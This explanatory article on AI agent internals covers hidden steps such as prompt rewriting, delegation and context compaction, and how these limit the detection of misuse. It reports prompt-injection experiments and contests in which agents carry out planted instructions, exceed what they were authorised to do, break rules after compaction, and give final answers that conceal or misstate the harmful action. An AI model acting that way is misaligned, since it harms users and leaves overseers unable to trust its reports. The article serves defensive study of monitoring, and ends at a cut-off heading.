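# Hidden steps in AI agent execution and the detection of misuse

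## What an agent does between a request and its answer

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model, a program trained to continue text, chooses an action. Ordinary software carries out the action through a tool, such as a file search or an email service, and returns the result to the model as more text. The model keeps choosing actions until it writes a message to the person instead. Everything the system does between the person's request and that answer is an internal step. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin (2026) mentions hundreds of tool uses before a single reply.

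An agent that leaks a file or runs an unauthorized program does so in one of these internal steps. The person who made the request will probably not see it happen. Anyone monitoring for misuse must rely on the system's logs.

The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the text that the model reads, runs the tools and keeps the state from one model call to the next. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven agents, nearly all of them for programming, and describe an agent as a model plus a harness. They divide the harness into seven parts: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, the memory, the safety controls, the coordination of further agents and the means of adding extensions. The smallest harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code, and the largest have around a million. (Machine-learning researchers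 also use "harness" for a test suite, an older sense that *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) separates from this one.) *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) explains that the harness determines what text reaches the model, which tools the model may use and where the state ends up. The harness therefore matters at least as much as the model for detecting misuse.

### One run in order

Suppose a clerk in an accounts office types "check this month's supplier invoices and email finance the total". The mechanics in this example come from published harnesses, mainly Codex.

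The harness first assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will read. The clerk's ten words are a small part of it. In Codex, Bolin explains, the prompt opens with general instructions and a list of the available tools. Then come a description of the files and network connections that the agent's command line may use, optional instructions from a configuration file, optional standing instructions gathered from several places, and a note on the current folder. The harness adds the user's own text after these. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority). The note on the current folder has the role "user" although the harness wrote it, so even someone with a complete copy of the prompt can't assume that the user wrote every message with that role.

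In some systems, software or a model also rewrites or expands the request before the acting model reads it, which is called prompt reformulation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the harness as an automatic prompt engineer for roughly this reason. The clerk's request might become an instruction to add up the gross amounts of all invoices dated September 2026 in the shared supplier folder and send the sum to a particular address. The clerk didn't specify gross or net amounts, which folder to use, or an address for "finance". The rewriting fills in these details, usually without the clerk seeing it. Not every agent does this. According to Bolin, Codex passes on the user's message as typed.

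Next, the model writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it acts. It may also draw up a list of tasks. Codex treats this list as a tool call, which is a structured request from the model to run a program, query a service or change a file. The list therefore leaves an entry like any other action. For the reasoning, however, the harness receives a summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt but the customer cannot.

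The first real action is a tool call to search the invoice store. Such tools often run on another organisation's server, and eight of the eleven harnesses in the study by Barbaste and colleagues support the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to them. The protocol's designers hold that a tool's server should receive only the context it needs, while the full conversation stays with the application that runs the agent. The sample request that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published with the July 2026 version accordingly contains little beyond the tool's name, the search words, and the name and version of the calling program. That version also dropped the session identifier, so the protocol no longer gives operators an identifier for grouping the calls of a single run.

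The tool runs and returns a result. The harness appends the result to the existing prompt and calls the model again. In the invoice run, the prompt now contains text from forty-odd outside companies as well as the clerk's request. *Security of AI Agents* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this mixing of user input and tool output as a new problem for data integrity.

The agent changes its plan as results come in. Three invoices turn out to be scans without readable text, so the agent writes a short program to extract the figures and runs it on the clerk's computer. Another is in euros, so it looks up an exchange rate. The clerk asked for neither step, though both may be sensible. He et al. point out that when an agent improves its plan by trying things and reading the feedback, each planning step already has side effects in the world. A supervisor therefore cannot check this kind of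 planning before anything happens.

The agent may also delegate the scans to a second agent. Delegation means giving another agent a task and the authority to do it. The first agent can sometimes do this in the same way it uses any other tool. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness that offers commands to start, list, wait for and terminate sub-agents alongside commands for reading files and searching the web. The sub-agent has its own prompt and loop, and the first agent may receive only a column of figures from it.

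A model can take in only so much text at once, so a long history can stop an agent from continuing its work. Context compaction avoids this by replacing earlier parts of the history with a shorter summary. After collecting a tool result, the harness in *Agents' Last Exam* checks whether the text has passed a threshold for compaction. Codex also compacts automatically. In an early version, the user had to ask for compaction, and the summary was ordinary text. Now OpenAI's service returns a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation but that the customer cannot read. Mini-SWE-Agent lets the history grow without compacting it.

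Finally the agent makes another tool call to email finance, then ends the loop with a message reporting that it checked 43 invoices and sent the total. Bolin notes that an agent's main output is often the files it has changed, rather than its final message. Nothing in the loop ensures that the message matches what happened. *AI Agents Under Threat* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites an email assistant that researchers deliberately built with a hidden flaw. When a user told it to write to a friend, it put a phishing link in the email and then reported the task as finished.

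### Who can see which step

Four parties might notice something wrong in the invoice run, and what each can see depends on the set-up. The table shows one plausible case, in which the harness runs on the clerk's computer, the model runs on its provider's servers, and outside companies operate the invoice store and the mail service. The security team has the usual logs of accounts, computers and email but does not collect the harness's log.

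| Event | User | Model provider | Tool's operator | Company's security team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harness assembles the prompt | Only the ten words typed | The whole prompt | Nothing | A connection to the provider |
| 2. Software rewrites the request | Usually nothing | The new wording; the original only if the harness sends both | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3. Model plans | A task list or a summary of the reasoning | The full reasoning | Nothing | Nothing |
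| 4. Agent searches the invoice store | Perhaps a status line | The tool call | Tool name, search words, calling program | An access entry under the clerk's account |
| 5. Invoices come back | Rarely the text | The full text, in the next prompt | What it sent | File names or data volume |
| 6. Agent replans, writes a program and runs it | Perhaps a request for approval | The program and its output | Nothing, since it runs on the clerk's computer | A new process on that computer |
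| 7. Agent delegates the scans | Perhaps a status line | The sub-agent's prompts, possibly as a separate conversation | Further calls, with no sign of which agent made them | More activity under the same account |
| 8. Harness compacts the history | A brief notice at most | The old history and its replacement | Nothing | Nothing |
| 9. Agent emails finance | What the final answer reports | Recipient and text, as the model wrote them | The message as sent | The message, in the mail log |
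| 10. Agent gives its final answer | The full answer | The full answer | Nothing | Nothing |

The provider sees the most, since nearly everything passes through the prompt. But it doesn't know what is normal in this accounts office, and it may keep none of the data. Bolin writes that for customers who have chosen zero data retention, OpenAI stores a decryption key but not the data. The security team knows the office well but sees mostly effects, such as an access, a process or an email. Collecting the harness's log would fill in much of the last column, but not the encrypted parts or what happens inside the tools. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that tools may operate outside the system's monitoring boundary and that operators cannot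 always see sub-agents or long chains of delegation.

### Where misuse starts and what it does

Misuse is the use of an agent's abilities beyond what someone authorised, and it can start with the user. In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs even when the person asking has no right to. Similarly, the clerk could add a few words to the invoice request to have the suppliers' bank details sent to a private address.

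Misuse can also start with prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads and the agent treats that text as an instruction. He et al. describe a backup tool whose instructions tell the agent to send an extra copy to an attacker. In the invoice run, the obvious place for such text is an invoice. The clerk's request would then be innocent, and a check of what users type would find nothing.

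An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker or any bad intent. The agencies imagine an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates because they require restarts. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) publicised a similar reported case. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, the agent removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and which the agent could not reverse. He et al. observe that a model may produce the wrong file name and send a confidential document to a recipient without clearance.

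Any of these beginnings can lead to unauthorised code execution, data leakage or tool misuse. Unauthorised code execution means running a program that nobody permitted. The script for the scanned invoices would qualify if the company forbids agents to run their own code. Data leakage means information reaches someone who should not have it. Deng and colleagues describe an agent asked to share confidential notes with a colleague whose address the user forgot to give. The agent may make up an address from the colleague's name and grant it access. An agent told to "email finance" could make the same mistake. Tool misuse means using a permitted tool for a purpose that was not permitted, such as approving a payment when the task was to add up invoices. The categories overlap, since an agent that emails out bank details has both misused the email tool and leaked data.

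### How the problem got its name

A survey by Deng and colleagues, later published in *ACM Computing Surveys*, covers research from January 2022 to April 2024 and names four gaps in knowledge about agent security: the unpredictability of multi-step user inputs, "complexity in internal executions", the variability of agents' operating environments, and interactions with untrusted external entities. They argue that an agent's internal execution is a chain with loops, running from reformatting the prompt through planning to using tools. Many of the states along the way are implicit, so an observer cannot easily inspect them, and many security problems go undetected until late.

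Deng and colleagues divide a single agent into perception, brain and action. Perception takes in the request and may rewrite it with an "input formatter". The brain is the language model, which reasons, plans and picks a tool. Action covers the tool's input and execution, the resulting observation and the closing message. The scheme fits the invoice run reasonably well until delegation, which belongs under their fourth gap because it involves other agents. They are slightly inconsistent in counting the reformatting of prompts as part of internal execution while discussing threats to perception mainly under the gap about user inputs.

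The claim about late detection is based on how agents are built, without measurements of how often anyone misses an internal step or how long discovery takes. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) still cites the four gaps, notes that later surveys took a broader view, and warns against confusing the range of threats described with the range tested on working agents.

### Three questions for the evidence

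A leak in the invoice run can go undetected because the company had no record of it, because nobody could make sense of the record, or because nobody read the alert. These failures need different remedies, so it helps to ask of each piece of evidence whether anything recorded the step, whether anyone understood the record, and whether anyone acted on it.

The harness is largely responsible for recording what an agent does. A trace is the ordered record of one run, including messages, tool calls and results. A span is one timed operation in the trace, linked to the operation that caused it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes the logging and tracing of every step in its definition of a harness, but actual harnesses may fall short of this. None of the seven parts that Barbaste and colleagues identify is devoted to observability, the degree to which an outsider can work out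 from the records what happened inside a system, though they mention transcripts as something that several parts share. A trace may also contain every message and still lack provenance, a record of where a piece of data or an instruction came from and what it influenced. The company would then know that the agent had sent out bank details, but not that a line in one supplier's invoice had prompted it to do so.

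A monitor is a program or model that examines the record of an agent's activity and raises alerts. An audit is a later examination of what the agent did and whether it had permission. According to the six agencies, both are difficult because agent logs are large, often repetitive and loosely structured. Malicious actions can also look legitimate in the logs. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments with the agent's privileges, so the audit log records these actions under a trusted name.

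Whether anyone acts depends on timing and on who has the authority to intervene. The agencies point out that agents can work faster than people can watch them. If a monitor flags the invoice email before it is sent, someone can hold it back. If the flag comes an hour after sending, the company can only ask the recipient to delete the email and try to stop the next one.

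## Why intermediate steps can hide misuse

Deng and colleagues claim that implicit internal states delay detection, which could mean several things. A company might check the wrong text, check the right steps one at a time when the harm lies in their combination, or keep a record that no longer contains the reason for an action. Five mechanisms can produce these failures, and a company that addresses one may still be exposed to the other four.

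### Five ways to lose sight of misuse

Prompt reformulation creates two versions of a request. If a filter checks the words the clerk typed but the model acts on a rewritten version, nobody has checked the instruction the model follows. In the invoice run, the rewriting software might fill in the wrong address for "finance". A filter on the clerk's ten words would pass them because they contain no address. Checking only the rewritten version doesn't fully solve this, since the rewriting may have removed suspicious wording. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, gives a related example in which software that cleans up text removes safety instructions that a later check relies on. The problem largely disappears if the harness keeps both versions and compares them.

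An agent's plan can hide a harmful aim by splitting it into ordinary steps. Someone who wants suppliers' bank details could have the agent list the suppliers, open their records, copy some columns into a spreadsheet and email it. Accounts staff do each of these things every week, and the step that completes the harm may look the most routine. Lotfi and Karim (2026) argue in *Securing Agentic AI* that acceptable steps can also add up to harm without an attacker. They describe an agent that allocates mobile network capacity and gradually lowers the priority of the part reserved for public-safety services. Each change passes a local check, but together they make the network miss its required recovery time. In their other example, a hospital agent brings forward several discharges that are each justified but together break a rule on how long patients should stay under observation. They offer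 both as illustrations and report no incident.

A tool call usually runs with properly granted permissions. For example, a clerk's account may be allowed to read invoices and send email, so the access log shows an authorised user taking authorised actions. Security researchers call one version of this the confused-deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority for a purpose that the person who granted it never approved. Lotfi and Karim point out that checking each tool's permissions can't prevent this, because the unintended effect comes from a combination of permitted actions.

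Even a full trace sometimes isn't enough to detect a violation. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) defines a class of tool calls that break an organisation's rules when the facts needed to recognise the violation are missing from the agent's context. For example, an agent might share a file with a colleague when no tool result mentions that the file is restricted to another team. A monitor that reads only the agent's trace lacks the same facts, so it would also need the organisation's data about files and people.

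Delegation makes it harder to tell who authorised an action. Suppose the first agent passes the scanned invoices to a second, which passes one in a foreign language to a translation agent at another company. Under Agent2Agent, a widely used protocol for such exchanges, each agent can identify only its immediate caller, according to Lotfi and Karim. If the translation agent then requests access to a file, the request doesn't include the clerk's name or the chain of handovers, so whoever grants access has to decide without knowing on whose behalf the agent is acting. The agent that delegated the work can't see the model, memory or tools that produced the result it receives. Standards for signed chains of delegation exist, but the protocols don't require them. According to Kim and colleagues, the field also hasn't settled whether to attribute an agent's action to the person, the agent or the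 individual task, so even a log that names everyone involved may leave responsibility unclear.

Context compaction can discard the reason for a later action. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this by giving seven models a rule during a conversation, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then a long series of harmless tasks, and finally a request that would break the rule. None of the models broke it when they could see the whole history. After the harness replaced the history with a summary, they broke it in 30% of 189 runs. Violation rates ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

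Agents seem to break the rule because compaction drops it from the summary. Chen had three other models vote on whether the summary still contained the rule in 81 of the compacted runs. The agent never broke the rule in the 18 runs where the summary kept it, but broke it in 40% of the runs where the summary left it out. GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rule in a long history without compaction. When the experimenter supplied a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of runs, but it never did so when the same summary included the rule. Compaction had no effect on violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved, but raised them by 50 percentage points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user.

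Chen used artificial scenarios and an aggressive compaction setting, so 30% is not an estimate for working agents. The experiment also had no auditors, but an auditor who read only the compacted history would see an agent emailing a contract to an outside lawyer and find no rule against it. If the harness archives the original history, the auditor can still find the rule there.

### The order of calls

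The point about combinations of steps has a precise form. Write a run as a sequence of actions and observations:

r = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₙ, oₙ)

Here aᵢ is the agent's i-th action, such as a tool call, and oᵢ is the result. A per-call detector applies a function d to each action separately and returns a verdict d(aᵢ), either "pass" or "flag". A sequence-level rule returns a single verdict on the whole sequence r, or on the part of it completed so far.

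In run A, an agent reads a confidential file and then sends a message to someone outside the company. In run B, it sends the message first and then reads the file. A detector that checks one call at a time, sees only the tool's name and the destination, and keeps no record of earlier calls will give the same two verdicts for both runs, in reverse order. If it passes both calls, it misses run A, where the message may contain the file's contents. If it flags either call, it also raises an alarm over run B, where the message was sent before the agent had read anything confidential. Better tuning can't fix this, because the detector's input doesn't include the order of the calls.

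A single bit of memory is enough to tell run A from run B. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) represents this kind of rule as a machine with two states. The machine starts in a state that allows sending. Once the program reads a file, the machine moves permanently to a second state, which rejects any attempt to send. Run A ends in a rejection and run B does not.

The argument depends on the detector receiving little information. A detector that also read the message might recognise the file's contents in run A without any memory, though a paraphrase would make this harder. The two-state rule also forbids some harmless actions. For example, an agent breaks it by reading the file and then emailing an outside visitor that a meeting will start late.

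Schneider explains why no monitor of this kind can be exact. Whether information flowed from the file into the message depends on whether a different file would have led to a different message. The monitor can't determine this because it observes only the actual run, not the other possible runs. A rule about order can therefore prevent leaks only by also forbidding some harmless runs.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this line of work to agents that use tools. A gate that has the run's history and allows or blocks each call before it happens can enforce a rule if every violation occurs at a definite point that the gate can recognise. For example, it can enforce a daily limit on payments to any one recipient by keeping a running total, and it can enforce a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access. It can't enforce a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow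 every payment, because it can't determine at the time of payment whether the confirmation will come, and it can't reverse the payment later. A ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients is difficult for a different reason, because it depends on a judgement about what counts as personal data, and that judgement will sometimes be wrong.

In realistic tasks, a rule for detecting misuse often has to track the data in the calls as well as their order. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) compares two runs in a simulated bank. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money, in that order. In the first run, it pays a supplier's invoice into an account that the lookup returned. In the second, it follows an instruction planted in an email and pays into an account whose number appears only in that email.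 The final call alone doesn't show which payment is legitimate, because the difference is in where the account number came from.

The two runs come from AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks for testing prompt injection. Kekatos and colleagues replayed its recorded banking runs with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and compared two rules. The first in effect flagged every payment. It caught 79% of the successful attacks but also flagged 11 of 25 harmless runs. The second flagged only payments to accounts that had not appeared in earlier account records. It caught 70% of the attacks and flagged 6 of the 25 harmless runs. Twenty-five runs is a small sample, but across 700 harmless banking runs with many different models, the second rule raised 75 fewer false alarms than the first. Using the account history reduced false alarms here but caught fewer attacks. The same tests showed that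 an attacker could falsify the history used by a simple version of the rule, but a stricter version withstood the attack.

Such rules work less well when the harm lies in what a text means, as with unsafe advice. Kekatos and colleagues also tried five general rules, each requiring some kind of approval before a risky type of action. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that people had labelled safe or unsafe, these rules flagged 24% of the unsafe records and 16% of the safe ones.

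Designers of working systems have found the same need for history. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a way to check tool calls against formally verified rules, notes that many policies can't be expressed using the current state alone. *ActPlane* (2026) examines a sample of 38 rules from 15 code repositories, chosen from a pool of 607 policies that an operating system could enforce. Eighteen of the 38 concern more than one event, but the researchers chose the sample to include both single-event and multi-event rules, so it doesn't show how common multi-event rules are.

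### Three harms in the invoice run

The invoice run can go wrong in each of the three ways described earlier. Suppose the company collects its usual logs and the harness keeps a full trace on the clerk's computer.

As an example of unauthorised code execution, the company might let the agent run its own scripts but no outside programs. One supplier's invoice comes with a small program for displaying it, and the agent runs the program to get the figures. In an example of data leakage, the agent builds a working spreadsheet that includes the suppliers' bank details, then attaches it to its email and sends it to an outside bookkeeping firm that it has mistaken for the finance department. In an example of tool misuse, one invoice is missing from the total because it is still waiting for approval. The clerk's account can approve invoices, so the agent uses it to approve this one.

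| Harm | Final answer | Ordinary system log | Two records to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code execution | "Checked 43 invoices and sent the total" | A process started under the clerk's account, as in most months | The tool result that delivered the program (trace) and the new process (computer's log) |
| Data leakage | "Checked 43 invoices and sent the total" | An email with an attachment, to a firm the company often writes to | The step that put bank details in the spreadsheet (trace) and the recipient (mail log) |
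| Tool misuse | "Checked 43 invoices and sent the total" | An approval under the clerk's name, within the clerk's limit | The clerk's original request (trace) and the approval (accounts system) |

The final answer in all three cases is true but leaves out the step that did the harm. The log entries are also true, but the computer's log doesn't show where the program came from, and an ordinary mail log doesn't show what was in the spreadsheet. The approval is the most awkward case because the accounts system lists the clerk as the approver, and without the trace the clerk would have trouble proving otherwise.

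To join two records, an investigator needs a detail that appears in both. In a small office, the account name and the time may be enough, but they probably won't be if ten agents work under the same account at once.

### What nobody can see and what somebody chose not to record

Some opacity is inherent in the model. It picks each action by calculating with billions of numbers, and an auditor couldn't tell from those numbers why it chose one address over another. Much of the rest exists because somebody decided not to record a step, or recorded it and decided not to share it.

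*PolicyGuard* (2026) contains a small example of unrecorded steps. ToolGuard, a system that checks an agent's tool calls against policy rules, looks up customer and reservation details before it allows a call. These lookups reach the agent's environment but don't appear in the recorded run, so *PolicyGuard* had to estimate their number from the guards' code.

Withholding the model's full reasoning from the customer, as OpenAI does with Codex, is also a choice. (Whether the reasoning would be a reliable guide to the agent's actions is a separate matter.)

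Missing approvals are a third case. Kekatos and colleagues found no explicit approval in any of AgentDojo's 6,899 recorded runs with GPT-4o. In those runs, the user writes a single message at the start and has no later turn to approve anything. They then looked at τ-bench, a collection of simulated airline and retail tasks whose rules require the agent to ask before it changes anything. The user gave explicit permission before the change in 1,039 of 1,980 runs. They conclude that the gap is fixable and not inherent to agent traces.

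An agent's tools also affect what its log can show. *Tether* (2026) includes a rule against uploading a copy of a particular file. The rule can refer directly to writing and copying files if the agent has a separate tool for each, but if the agent uses a general command line, each event is a string of text and the rule can only approximate the same intention. A company that gives its agent a command line for flexibility will have a log that is harder to check.

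Choices like these cause most of the concealment in reformulation, delegation and compaction. A harness can keep the original request, pass on the name of the person who started the chain, and archive the history before compacting it. Kim and colleagues note that finer logs improve detection but use more storage and computing power and expose more private data. Misuse hidden by planning or valid permissions is harder to detect, because every step can be on record and still look ordinary. Even then, an investigator can establish that bank details went to an outside firm without looking inside the model. The model's inherent opacity matters more when a company wants to know why the details were sent, for instance whether the agent misread an address or followed planted text.

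### Do agents leave more evidence than people?

If the clerk had done the invoices by hand, the company would have a few file-access entries and an email, but no record of which lines the clerk read, in what order, or what the clerk made of them. A harness, by contrast, can keep all the text that goes into the model and every call that comes out. Lotfi and Karim themselves say that agents, unlike human operators, can produce structured and verifiable traces, and may turn out to be easier to audit than the processes they replace. If so, talk of hidden steps is misleading, and the problem is that nobody reads the records or responds to them in time.

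Much of this objection is right. Anyone who compared the full trace with the ordinary logs could find all three harms in the table, and a company has no such trace for its human staff. But someone has to keep the trace. Lotfi and Karim say that designers have to build in auditability from end to end, and that the means of logging and attributing agents' actions are neither standardised nor mandatory. Human staff also have some advantages that the comparison leaves out. A manager can ask the clerk what happened, and the clerk will probably still remember a company rule after a long afternoon of other work. An agent asked the same question can answer only from the history it still has, which after compaction may be a summary without the rule.

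A large record also takes a lot of reading. Lotfi and Karim write that a single agent may make thousands of tool calls, while a person reviews only a handful of decisions. Automatic rules can narrow the search, but the five general rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs. At that rate, a company with 1,000 harmless runs a day would get about 290 false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues consider such rules suitable for picking out runs for human review, but not for blocking actions.

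There may also be very little time to respond. In the 1,931 successful attacks that Kekatos and colleagues replayed, an alarm would have come before the final harmful call in 52% of cases, at that call in 18% and never in 30%. When the alarm came before the final harmful call, the median lead was one tool call. A person usually can't read and judge an alert between two tool calls, so the early warning would help only if software could pause the run.

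The claim about hidden steps is fully true when a provider, a tool's operator or another company running an agent doesn't share its records of part of the run, because the company investigating misuse then can't get the evidence. If the harness keeps a full trace, misuse stays hidden mainly because nobody combines the records and reads them.

### How surveys in 2026 restate the gap

Several surveys in 2026 repeat that an agent's internal execution is hard to follow, but most add little evidence. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes the phrase "Complexity in Internal Executions" from Deng and colleagues but applies it to a different worry, that a model's mistake can turn into an irreversible action in the world. It also says that actions that look harmless alone can form a dangerous chain, but doesn't measure how often a monitor misses one. *A Survey of Agentic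 AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists the earlier survey as prior work and says that behaviour becomes harder to predict and audit as agents become more autonomous, alongside a table of autonomy levels adapted from earlier academic and industry sources. When surveys draw on one another like this, their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Kim and colleagues come closest to the original claim about detection. They describe threats in which no single input or action looks malicious by itself, citing two earlier works for this. Their own evidence comes from examining the defences in six open-source agents, three for programming and three for using the web. All six had at least partial monitoring, but none tracked how information flowed from one step to another or managed the identities of agents. Six is a small sample, and the presence of a feature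 doesn't show that it works. Still, the pattern fits the objection about record-keeping fairly well, since these agents have some monitoring but lack the means to trace what influenced an action or on whose authority the agent took it.

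## What controlled attacks reveal about concealed actions

An agent's code shows which safeguards it has, but not how often it does something unauthorised without its user noticing. To measure that, researchers give an agent a legitimate task, plant a malicious instruction in material it will read, and compare its actions with the user's request. Because they chose the instruction, they know which action to look for, while someone investigating a real incident usually doesn't.

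The most important case here is a run in which the agent takes the unauthorised action, completes the user's task, and gives a final answer that shows no sign of that action. In the invoice run, finance would receive the right total and the clerk would read a true report, while the suppliers' bank details went to a stranger. Each of the main experiments scores only one or two of these three outcomes.

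### Two tasks in one run

The usual test bed is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), whose recorded runs Kekatos and colleagues replayed. It simulates four settings: an office with email, calendar and files; a team on the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each setting has a list of user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a list of attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. *AgentDojo* pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, so the bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals make 144 test cases. The four settings together have 97 user tasks and 629 test cases.

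After each run, ordinary code checks, for example, whether the money moved in the simulated setting. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that misled the agent might mislead the judge too. They report three rates. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share in which it carries out the attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo also runs the attacker's goals as ordinary requests. This helps distinguish an agent that resisted an attack from one that couldn't do what the attacker wanted.

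In the 2024 tests, which are now dated, the ten models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best of them in under 25% of cases, and adding a detector reduced this to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task too.

These rates don't measure how often the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. Utility under attack is meant to exclude runs with harmful side effects, and the attack success rate ignores the user's task. None of the three rates depends on whether the final answer mentions the attacker's action. In a later contest on AgentDojo, described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), contestants won only if the agent completed both tasks. However, the main results count only the attacker's task, to match the automated attacks in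 the same study.

### How often the final answer gives no sign

In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) extended AgentDojo with a check of the agent's final answer. They tested four models, now fairly old, on a larger version of the benchmark with 949 cases. GPT-4o read each final answer and judged whether it disclosed the planted action, for instance by mentioning an account number that the user had never supplied. Lee and colleagues call a successful attack covert if the answer does not disclose that action. The table shows the rates they measured with no defence in place, as shares of the 949 cases, for an established AgentDojo attack and a new one designed to stay covert.

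| Model | Older attack: succeeded | Older attack: covert | New attack: succeeded | New attack: covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 29.7% | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22.0% | 11.8% | 32.5% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6% | 9.8% | 38.5% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8% | 34.7% | 47.8% | 38.5% |

Between 47% and 83% of the successful attacks in the table were covert. Even the older attack, which wasn't designed to be covert, was covert at least half the time. But the share depends heavily on the attack, so a success rate alone doesn't reliably show how many attacks a user would miss. A third attack succeeded on Llama-3.3-70B about as often as the new one, in 32.1% of cases, but was covert in only 2.6%.

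The study counts an answer as covert if it doesn't mention the planted action, even if the agent failed to complete the user's task. In those failed cases, some users might have noticed that something was wrong because their bill was still unpaid. A model judged whether each answer disclosed the action. Lee and colleagues found that its judgements agreed well with those of human reviewers, but people didn't check every condition that included a defence.

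A much larger experiment made concealment part of the attacker's job. The security company Gray Swan AI ran a public contest with several AI developers and two government institutes, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, code first checked that the agent had taken the harmful action, and then a language model checked that the final answer concealed it. (Seven scenarios used only the first check and two only the second.)

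The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the second check in about 53% of those. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely took the harmful action, and its answer passed in 24% of the cases where it did. The smaller Claude models were less resistant and their answers passed more often, but this pattern didn't hold across companies.

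Dziemian and colleagues didn't score the user's task separately, and in some scenarios the harm is that the task itself is spoiled. In one, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, and the attacker wants the assistant to post one star and tell the user that it posted five. This is arguably worse than an omission because the answer is false, but the user could discover it by looking at the review, whereas checking the total in the invoice run would reveal nothing.

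Only one attempt in 200 against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants found at least one successful attack on it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that count towards the main results. The second figure matters more when an attacker can keep trying. But the contest conditions favoured attackers, because contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers had also asked providers to switch off their extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

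### Newer models and stronger attackers

The models in that contest are no longer current. Gray Swan has since repeated the contest, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its human attackers may be finding fewer attacks that work. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. It also reports that the fixed attacks used in early tests had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025.

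They then show that these low rates depend on the attacker. They built 100 artificial scenarios in which an agent has two unrelated sets of tools, such as one for booking tutoring and one for recording health data, and the user's request needs only the first set. An attack succeeds if the agent's next step is one particular call from the second set, with almost exactly the right details. The attacker was a group of AI agents with up to 320 tries per scenario.

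Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, resisted every try in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 6. Gemini 3.6 Flash and three models with publicly available weights (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) resisted in one each. When Kurakin and colleagues had weaker Gemini models run the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios over 150 tries. The number fell to 87 when Gemini 4 Argon itself was the attacker. A company that tests its agent only against older, weaker models could wrongly conclude that the agent is safe.

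These figures are for the models alone, because Kurakin and colleagues had switched off Google's separate defences. In a smaller test with those defences on, a version of the same method succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo cases against Gemini 3.6 Flash. That test used a different attacking model and only 25 tries, so the difference in results doesn't measure how much the defences help.

Most of the planted actions in this study are deliberately harmless in themselves. A model may refuse a plainly malicious instruction because it is harmful, even if it would obey any other instruction in the same place. Using harmless actions makes the test more relevant to detecting misuse, because an unrequested entry in a health record would look routine in a log.

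Kurakin and colleagues score only the agent's next step after it reads the planted text, and don't score the user's task or the final answer. The planted text arrives in the result of the last tool call that the user's task needs, so the agent has normally booked the tutoring session by then. The experiment therefore sets up the conditions for the agent to complete the task and also take an unrequested action, but it stops before the agent reports to the user.

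### Code, data and misleading tools

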